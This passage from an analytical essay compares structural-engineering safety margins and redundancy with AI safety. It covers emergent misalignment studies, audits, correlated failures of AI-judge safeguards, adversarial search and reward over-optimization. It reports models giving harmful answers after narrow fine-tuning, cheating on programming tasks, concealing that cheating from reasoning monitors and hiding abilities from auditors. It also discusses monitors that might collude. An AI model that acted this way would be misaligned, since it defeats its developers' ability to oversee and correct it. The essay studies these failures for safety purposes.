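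A larger factor on the earthquake load could have kept the whole frame from yielding, but at great expense. ASCE 7 lets designers divide the earthquake force by 8 for the most ductile steel frames. Such frames may be about three times as strong as the reduced force requires, for instance because designers choose larger members to limit sway. Ductility has to make up the rest, a factor of at least 8/3, or about 2.7. Without it, the frame would need to be that much stronger. The designers had in effect already given up this margin, based on tests that did not represent the joints in real buildings.

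### Emergent misalignment

AI developers have also been wrong about how a system will respond. They often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, and they usually expect the effects to stay within the task those examples cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning.

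The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The experiment used two control groups to find the cause. One group of models learned from secure code, to test whether any training on code would have the same effect. The other learned from the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that explained it was for teaching, to test whether the effect came from the flaws themselves or from the assistant's apparent intention to harm the user. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither group showed the effect.

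The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study reported a rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and found the effect again in GPT-4o. They then tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. To separate emergent misalignment from the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause, they compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in both training runs. A developer who tried the training on a small model first would probably have seen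 nothing wrong, much as laboratory tests before the Northridge earthquake used smaller beams than those in real buildings.

Other researchers have found the effect more widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four large model families it covers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on narrow medical, finance or sports datasets.

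However, *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports similar behavior after training on harmless data. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on a taste for toilet humor. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Because these rates come from different experiments, they don't show that harmless data is as bad as insecure code, but they illustrate why a misalignment rate should be compared with a control.

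Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. But under prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, early stopping worked for only one of the two most affected models. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, while the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained version.

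Other remedies can also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions, first on their own and then with an instruction to fill in a template that looked like computer code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | Misaligned answers with the code template |
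|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

After training models on insecure code, the researchers also trained them on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Training on insecure code for teaching had been one of the original controls, but GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

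Once inspectors suspected the joints after the Northridge earthquake, they could look behind the walls to check them. Someone testing an AI model has to guess which prompts will reveal the fault, and a stricter pass mark does not make up for a wrong guess. In the GPT-4o results, the rate with the template was more than 50 times the rate without it, while the sample certificate requires a margin of only three.

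In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A developer who had asked only the usual questions would have measured a failure rate of zero, and multiplying that rate by a safety factor would not have changed it.

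## Whether redundancy protects against an unforeseen load

A structural engineer can't look up a load that is missing from the code, just as an AI developer can't write a test question for a fault nobody has thought of. Somes (1973), in *Abnormal Loading on Buildings and Progressive Collapse*, concluded from surveys of collapses that only a small minority involve a type of load the designer had considered. Somes doubted that anyone could list all the other types, partly because new technology keeps creating more.

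Engineers therefore also try to make buildings robust, so that a building can lose a part without collapsing out of proportion to the damage. They can do this without knowing what will destroy the part.

### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-story block of flats in London, built from precast concrete panels. At about 5:45 a.m. on May 16, 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match and ignited gas that had leaked from a faulty nut behind the cooker. The explosion blew out the wall that held up the corner of the floor above. That floor fell, the walls and floors above it followed, and the debris broke the floors below one after another, almost to the ground.

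The collapse killed four people and injured 17. On the lower floors only the living rooms fell, and at that hour most tenants were in their bedrooms. Only one of the four flats directly above the explosion had anyone living in it.

The building complied with the regulations. According to *What went wrong and why* (1968), a summary of the official inquiry in the trade magazine *Building*, the investigators found "a blind spot" among the people who designed such blocks. Most structural engineers working on them had not considered that a collapse could spread, and many other blocks could probably have fallen the same way.

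Banning gas from Ronan Point would have prevented the explosion, but Leyendecker and Ellingwood (1977) point out in *Design to Reduce the Risk of Progressive Collapse* that the building would have been just as fragile without gas. They contrast Ronan Point with a panel building in Algeria that lost several panels to a bomb but stayed up because the parts around the hole were strong enough and well enough connected to carry the extra load.

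A simple product separates the cause of the damage from its spread:

chance of a widespread collapse = chance of an abnormal event × chance that it destroys a member × chance that the damage spreads.

In American data from around 1970, gas explosions struck 18 homes per million each year, and about 9% of them did severe damage. At that rate, a tower of 110 homes, roughly the size of Ronan Point, has a 1% chance of a severe explosion over 60 years. The chance of a widespread collapse would also be 1% if the damage always spread, but 1 in 10,000 if it spread one time in 100. Designers can reduce the chance that damage spreads without knowing how often explosions happen or how many are severe, and this also lowers the risk from bombs, trucks and anything else that starts with the loss of one member.

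### Ties, alternative paths and key elements

The British government issued new rules within months and wrote them into the building regulations in 1970. Designers now have three main methods. They can tie the building together with continuous steel, so that a floor that loses its support hangs from the structure around it instead of falling. They can calculate whether the load would have another path to the ground if a wall or column were removed. If too much of the building would fall without a particular member, they can make that member a key element. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* defines a key element as a member on which the stability of the rest of the structure depends, and requires it to withstand 34 kilonewtons per square meter, both horizontally and vertically. That is about 710 pounds per square foot, or 14 times the live load for an office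 floor.

The figure of 34 kPa came from gas explosions, although the government's circular did not include this explanation. In a survey of 122 severe gas explosions, at most four exceeded it. Critics objected that a steady pressure poorly represents a sudden blast, and that designing for it might not protect a column from a truck. Their objection applies to any design load. The alternative-path check avoids it because the designer tests the structure with the column removed, whatever the cause. But critics said this method was too complicated, and that an explosion could destroy more than one member.

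A wall with a large margin against ordinary loads can still fail easily under an unforeseen one. Leyendecker and Ellingwood simulated gas explosions in an eight-story brick building. When the average pressure was 2 pounds per square inch, a section of wall on the top floor failed 83% of the time, while the same section on the ground floor failed 0.3% of the time. The top wall carries the least weight, so it has the largest margin against being crushed. But it is also the easiest to push over, because little weight above holds it in place.

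### Ductility and damage tolerance

An alternative load path also depends on ductility, which many welded joints lacked in the Northridge earthquake. Suppose two hangers share a load of 90. Each should hold 60, but one has a flaw and can hold only 40. If the steel is ductile, the flawed hanger stretches and keeps carrying 40, while the sound one carries the other 50. If the steel is brittle, the flawed hanger snaps and the whole 90 moves to the sound one, which also snaps because it can hold only 60.

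The ductile floor also sags, which gives people time to leave or prop it up. This is why ASCE 7 allows a higher chance of failure where members would bend and give warning.

Aircraft engineers once relied mainly on retiring parts after a fixed number of flights, calculated from the loads they expected. If the real loads were worse, a crack could start before the part was retired. Under the later approach, called damage tolerance, engineers assume that the part is already cracked. They calculate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that breaks the part, and schedule several inspections within that time. They may also arrange the structure so that neighboring parts can carry the load if one breaks.

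If a crack takes 12,000 flights to become dangerous and inspectors look every 4,000 flights, they have three chances to find it. If they catch 80% of cracks each time, the chance that they miss it all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This assumes that a crack they missed once is no harder to find than any other, but they may miss a crack every time if a bracket hides it.

### Bumpers and two lines of defense

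*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends robust design for AI because the usual way of calculating risk requires a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for systems built on language models. Its suggestions include several different kinds of filter on what a model reads and writes, and software that hands control to a person when something unusual happens.

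Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by the alignment researcher Sam Bowman, sets out a fuller strategy. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model as well as they can and audit it at several points, using many methods at once. Some auditors study the network's internal workings, while others try to provoke bad behavior. If they find signs of misalignment, the developers look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

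Bowman does not expect any one audit to be reliable, but he thinks half a dozen "largely-independent" defenses should catch any dangerously misaligned model that is no more capable than a human expert. As in damage tolerance, he assumes that there may be a flaw and aims to find it in time. He expects the strategy to stop working for systems much more capable than people, and this stated limit serves as its design load.

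The evidence that audits work is mixed. Anthropic found that versions of Claude 3.7 still in training were cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected this by adjusting the training. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams found a harmful objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In another exercise, auditors who could study only what the models wrote failed to identify which models were hiding their abilities.

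Bowman also warns about repeating the audits. Suppose training produces an aligned model 90% of the time, and the audits pass every aligned model but also 5% of misaligned ones. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.6%.

If training produces an aligned model only 10% of the time, a model that passes the same audits has a 31% chance of being misaligned. A regulator would need to know how good the audits are and how often training fails, and nobody can measure the training failure rate directly. The 5% may also rise, because each correction favors models that happen to evade the audits.

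Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defense. The first is to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, with AI systems helping people judge its work. The second is a set of safeguards in case that training fails. Developers treat the model like an untrusted employee, limit what it can access, and have other AI systems monitor what it does.

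Yudkowsky also puts a well-meaning AI first and outside safeguards second. But Shah and colleagues do not require the defenses to hold for arbitrarily capable AI, because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps. They prepare for the next few increases and leave the rest for later.

### Failures with a shared cause

Extra layers protect less the more often they fail together. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

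Now let a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. This cause is present 2% of the time. For each layer still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail independently in about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ = 2.05%,

about 20 times the figure for independent layers. Adding more layers hardly helps:

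| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With three layers, halving the probability of the shared cause would roughly halve the risk, while adding a fourth layer would lower it by only about 2.5%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such shared causes among seven alignment techniques. Five of the techniques are fairly easy to add to present methods or might become so:

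- training on people's ratings;
- training on ratings from another AI that follows written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system and hopes that it will outperform its teacher;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it.

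Dung and Mai judged whether each technique might fail under various conditions:

| Condition | People's ratings | AI ratings | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| AI starts pretending to be aligned early in training | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
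| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

A developer who combined people's ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalization would have three layers with nearly the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, though nobody knows whether they work well together. The condition in the last row applies to all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future,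 so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

The table contains judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that may fail under the same condition could still fail on different occasions. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, so we can't use it to estimate how often both of Google DeepMind's lines of defense would fail together.

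### Measurements of layers failing together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured something closer to that. Yang tested safeguards meant to block 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a production database. Some of the safeguards were AI judges, and one was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
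|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from the same company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Together, the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, since 0.105 raised to the power 1.3 is about 0.05. In the earlier calculation, this would correspond to nearly half of each judge's misses having a shared cause, rather than a fifth. Some cases may simply be hard for any judge, but Yang's data can't show whether that is the cause. Judges from different companies did little better in the comparisons with reliable records.

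The fixed rules do not use a language model, which may be why their misses overlapped so little with the judges'. But Yang did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards. The rules were also weak outside the area they were written for, missing 53% of harmful actions in a separate set of cases largely about cloud computing.

Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A regulator who approved each safeguard by its own score would have counted this as an improvement, although the combined system was no safer. The second model in the sample certificate should therefore be tested together with the agent it checks.

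Programmers have known for decades that redundant programs can fail together. Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested whether independently written programs for the same task would fail independently. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

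AI-written programs have the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 cases in which programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), researchers had groups of five programs vote on each answer. The groups achieved only 44% of the reliability gain that independent programs would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

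These experiments concern bugs, not misaligned goals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds for safety checks, AI judges used together lose some of their independence as the load on them increases.

### When the damage is not local

Redundancy has a limit even in buildings. British designers usually check what happens if a building loses one member. Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011) reports that the guidance for this check had hardly changed in 40 years, while the usual spacing of columns had grown from 6 by 6 meters to as much as 13.5 by 18. At the widest spacing, an interior column can hold up nearly seven times as much floor as before. Arup recommended reviewing whether the loss of one member was still a demanding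 enough test.

When the initial damage is large, strong connections can make the collapse worse. In *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024) built a two-story concrete building, which stayed up when they removed the two columns next to one corner. When they also removed the corner column, the part around it fell but the rest stayed up. They had made the connections strong enough to bridge a small gap but weaker than the columns, so the connections broke before the falling part could drag down the rest. In a simulation of a conventional design with full-strength connections, losing the same three columns brought down the whole building.

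An AI company could borrow this idea by limiting what its agents share, such as passwords and permission to change one another's files, and automatically cutting off that shared access when one agent misbehaves. But this helps only if the fault is confined to that agent. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a flaw from training is in every copy from the start, including any copy used as a monitor. Emergent misalignment also affects more than one part of a model's behavior, since training on insecure code can change its answers about money or medicine.

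The undamaged part of a building is also passive, so when a wall fails, the columns beside it carry as much load as their strength allows. An AI monitor, however, may itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees, so Shah and colleagues want any argument that relies on monitoring to hold even if AI systems collude. An AI that searches for gaps between the layers could also make them fail together more often than any test suggested. Bowman warns that an AI far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the audits in ways no human tester would have discovered.

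## Loads that come from an adversary or an optimizer

If one joint in a thousand on a steel tower is defective, a truck that runs into a joint by accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting that one. A saboteur who has read the inspection records will go straight to it. Reliability calculations for ordinary buildings assume loads that, like wind or the truck, are not aimed at weak points. AI systems also face people who deliberately search for weaknesses, and their own training is a search for whatever earns the highest score.

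### "There exists" and "for all"

Yudkowsky argues in *AI safety mindset* that this makes security harder than ordinary engineering "in a deep sense", and he explains why with a metaphor from mathematical logic. A bridge builder needs to show that there exists a design that stands (a Σ1 statement), while a security engineer needs to show that there exists a design that survives all attacks the opponent can think of (a Σ2 statement).

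A builder can confirm a "there exists" statement with one example, such as a bridge that is standing. A security engineer has to confirm a "for all" statement, which requires covering every case, and a failed attack shows only that the design resists that attack. The security engineer therefore has more trouble both finding a good design and knowing that it is good.

Adding parts to a design can also weaken it. The German Enigma machine encrypted messages by passing each letter through a set of rotating wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the letters more, but it also meant the machine could never encrypt a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers greatly.

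The metaphor is unfair to bridge builders, though, because a building code also contains a "for all" requirement. The structure must have an acceptably small chance of failure under all loads within the code's limits. A bridge standing today has survived only the loads it has met so far, as the Tacoma Narrows bridge had for four months before it collapsed.

Engineers can check a structure against every load it must carry because they know the limits on those loads and can find the worst case within them, for example by comparing bending moments on a beam. Nobody can rank attacks this way. Engineers can also leave out natural loads that are rare enough, because how often those loads occur doesn't depend on the design. An attacker picks the load after studying the design, and may prefer a rare one because the designer left it out.

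Yudkowsky limits the attacks to those that the opponent can "cognitively access". A designer can estimate that limit for human opponents from what skilled attackers have managed before, but nobody knows where it lies for an AI much more capable than people.

### Random failures and searched-for failures

A lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a million combinations, and one of them opens it. Someone who tries 1,000 combinations at random has a chance of success of

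1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 = 0.1%.

Now suppose the lock is badly made and each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. A person who listens for the clicks needs at most 60 tries. The lock still has a million combinations, but the 1 in a million chance that a random guess opens it is no longer useful for predicting how long it will stay shut.

A flaw in an AI system that affects one input in a million is similar. If inputs arrive at random, the flaw has a return period of a million inputs, and the system's owner can calculate the chance of a failure over any number of them. If somebody is searching for the flaw and each attempt gives a hint about the next, they may find it almost at once. They can then use it repeatedly, so the failures are no longer independent. Against a perfect searcher, the failure rate that matters to the owner is the rate on the worst input, which is 1, rather than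 the average over all inputs, which is 0.000001.

The sample certificate allowed a coding agent one serious failure in a billion actions. If an attacker who knows how to trick the agent into a serious failure is behind one action in a million, the failure rate is at least one in a million, however reliable the agent is on its other actions. That is a thousand times the permitted rate, and the owner should expect about ten serious failures over the 10 million actions that the certificate covers.

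Random testing offers little reassurance here. The three million failure-free trials that would support a failure rate of one in a million have a 74% chance of missing a flaw that affects one input in ten million.

A larger margin helps against wind because stronger winds are rarer, but it may not help against an attacker. *AI safety mindset* compares some security measures to a gate 100 meters high in the middle of a desert. Raising the gate to 200 meters would achieve nothing, because an intruder would walk around it.

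### How engineers design against attackers

Some structures have to withstand deliberate attack, and engineers first decide how strong an attacker to design for. The American Society of Civil Engineers publishes a standard for protecting buildings from explosions, and the US Department of Defense has its own rules for military buildings. The owner or the government chooses a threat, such as a vehicle bomb of a certain size, and the designer calculates the load the building must resist if the bomb goes off at the nearest point a vehicle can reach.

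That distance is often the cheapest thing to change. By a standard rule of blast engineering, peak pressure depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the weight of explosive. If barriers double the distance, a bomb must be eight times as heavy to produce the same pressure at the wall. Owners of old bridges use the same approach when they keep ships away from the piers instead of strengthening the piers.

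The nuclear industry calls its assumed attacker the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version describes a group of well-trained people who are willing to die, know which equipment matters and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission publishes this general description but not details such as the number of attackers, which are secret. Plant owners must show that their guards, barriers and procedures can defeat this group, and the commission stages mock attacks to check.

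Officials set the limits on the threat by studying intelligence about real groups and considering how large a force a private company can reasonably be expected to fight off, rather than by choosing a return period. Under American rules, plant owners need not defend against an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. The design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about who is responsible for what, and an attack could still exceed it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the commission raised the threat that plants must be able to meet.

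The nuclear rules are a better model for an AI certificate than wind loads are. The sample certificate already lists the assumed kinds of attacker, and a regulator could add how much skill, time and money each kind has. But nuclear plant owners also benefit from fences and guards, which make each attempt dangerous and hard to repeat. Someone who attacks an AI system over the internet can usually try many times at little risk. A regulator who copied the nuclear rules would also have to decide which attackers the developer must defend against and which are the government's responsibility.

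### Optimization as a load

A system can find the weak point in its instructions without wanting to harm anyone. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it observes would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that it could score far higher by setting up machines that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Anyone who expects a reward to produce art is making a "for all" claim that every other way of earning it scores lower.

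MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* gives the example of an AI that only answers questions and picks the answer it predicts will achieve the stated goal. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. An answer that made the patient give up and die would count as a complete success, because the disease would be gone at no cost.

Both examples are hypothetical, but researchers have measured a milder version. Developers who train a language model on people's preferences usually first train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the harder the developers optimize, the more they select for answers that exploit those mistakes.

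*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how much this lowers quality. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, now several generations old. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model, scored the result with the large one, and treated its score as the true quality.

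They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model, using a quantity called KL divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is than the old one to give each answer, and averages this over the new model's answers. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

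ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the divergence, true quality followed these two curves:

best-of-n sampling: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors erode that gain. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

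With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | True quality, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

This looks like a load an engineer could design for. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality also declines slowly past its peak, much as ductile steel sags instead of collapsing. But the small reward model's score keeps rising during the decline, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice that quality is falling.

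Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimization pushes the model toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, quality would keep rising half as fast as the score.

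KL divergence shares some faults with the other proposed units of load. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality, so the researchers warn against using it to compare methods. Measuring the load on a beam by total weight has the same weakness.

In these experiments, larger and more capable language models did not put more strain on the reward model. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews later work, reports one comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

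Gao and colleagues advise caution in extending that result. Their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers say the curves may no longer hold once models can. The experiment also treated the large reward model as a perfect stand-in for people, so it leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and what they want.

### What later work found

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimize too, and that the second formula, the one for reinforcement learning, also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

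More data raises the safe amount of optimization, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the possible gain in quality grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fitted this closely. A developer should therefore increase the permitted divergence only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant, doubling the limit that suits 1,000 comparisons takes about a million comparisons, and doubling it again takes about a trillion. Each doubling of the limit raises the possible gain by only 41%.

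Developers can also stop partway, collect fresh judgments and train a new reward model, much as aircraft owners schedule inspections. If α and β stay the same in every round, the reinforcement learning formula implies that splitting the optimization into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final quality. Going from 1 round to 10 therefore helps as much as going from 10 to 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but helps less each time.

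All this assumes that limiting divergence also limits the harm from optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that the original model gives one worthless answer once in a million times, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. If training makes the model give that answer 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, so a limit that allows that would also allow this change, although it makes the model slightly worse.

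The same mathematics shows that loosening the limit can raise quality indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found signs of light tails, but they doubt that the errors are unrelated to quality and warn that future reward models could have heavy tails. Hydrologists are similarly unsure how heavy the tails of flood distributions are.

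A flawed score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model scoring every answer exactly 5 points too high would still rank them all correctly and do no harm. It also cites an analysis in which quality could improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A regulator therefore can't look up one standard curve and has to ask how the errors relate to the behavior that training favors.

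*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that got worse early in its training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer, cited more sources and sounded more like a lawyer's, so someone judging by appearance would have thought it had improved. But on a separate set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had answered incorrectly.

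Training can also hide the evidence of a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from Google's released models, in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

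A limit on divergence may have a similar side effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a penalty for divergence led a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The owner of the Boston molasses tank knew about the leaks that its brown paint hid, but a developer who penalizes a model's reasoning may not know what the penalty has hidden.

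### Whether an aligned system is an adversary

One objection to the comparison with security is that a well-aligned AI system is on its owner's side, so nobody needs to defend against it. Yudkowsky agrees in *AI safety mindset* that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but he calls that a large "if". He doubts that people could ever build something secure against a superintelligence, or know that they had. He advises people to avoid facing one as an opponent, which is also the purpose of the omnipotence test.

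The reply assumes that the alignment method has already worked, which a regulator deciding whether to certify the method can't take for granted. It also doesn't cover attacks by other people. A well-meaning agent can act on text that an attacker planted, just as a loyal employee can fall for a con artist. And an AI system is not aligned at the start of training, when the search for high scores may already favor the wrong behavior.

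A commenter on *AI safety mindset* thought the article confused two different dangers. In the first, developers optimize a system for some target and regret it when they get exactly that target, as with Schmidhuber's compression. The commenter considered it a sensible precaution here to assume that a powerful search will find any mistake in the target. In the second, developers optimize for one target and get a system that pursues another. The commenter agreed that this is a real problem, but said the article only asserted that it resembles working against an intelligent opponent. A reply defended the comparison, saying that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one. Developers could then fix every difference they had noticed without showing that none remained, just as fixing every known security hole does not show that a program is secure.

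The evidence for the first danger is much better. In the reward experiments, ordinary training found mistakes in a score without any sign of intent. In the Google run, the model stopped mentioning much of its cheating, but the penalty could have caused that without any plan to deceive. A standard could require protection against the first danger now, with measured limits on how hard developers optimize against a given reward model. For the second, it would need to define an adversary with bounded capabilities, as the nuclear industry does, except that the adversary would be the system itself.

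The same commenter also argued that some methods of controlling AI would fail for simpler reasons, such as making systems 100 times as expensive to run. The commenter preferred to fix those faults first and apply the security mindset once there were workable methods to attack, and guessed that early cryptographers would have done well to work in that order too. MIRI also sees no sense in being "infinitely skeptical" of results that might help, and recommends thinking in probabilities. It is easier to assign probabilities for outside attackers, whose skill and budget people can estimate, than for an AI system that may be better than its testers at finding what they missed.

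## Testing to the design load and beyond

Structural engineers can look for what they missed by loading a structure, or a copy of it, and comparing the result with their calculations. AI developers test their models too, but a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

### Proof tests, tests to destruction and scale models

In a proof test, engineers load a structure somewhat beyond what it should carry in service, then check it for damage. Because a sound structure survives the test, they can test the same one that people will use. A pass shows that the structure could carry the test load when tested, but not how much more it could have carried or how long it will last.

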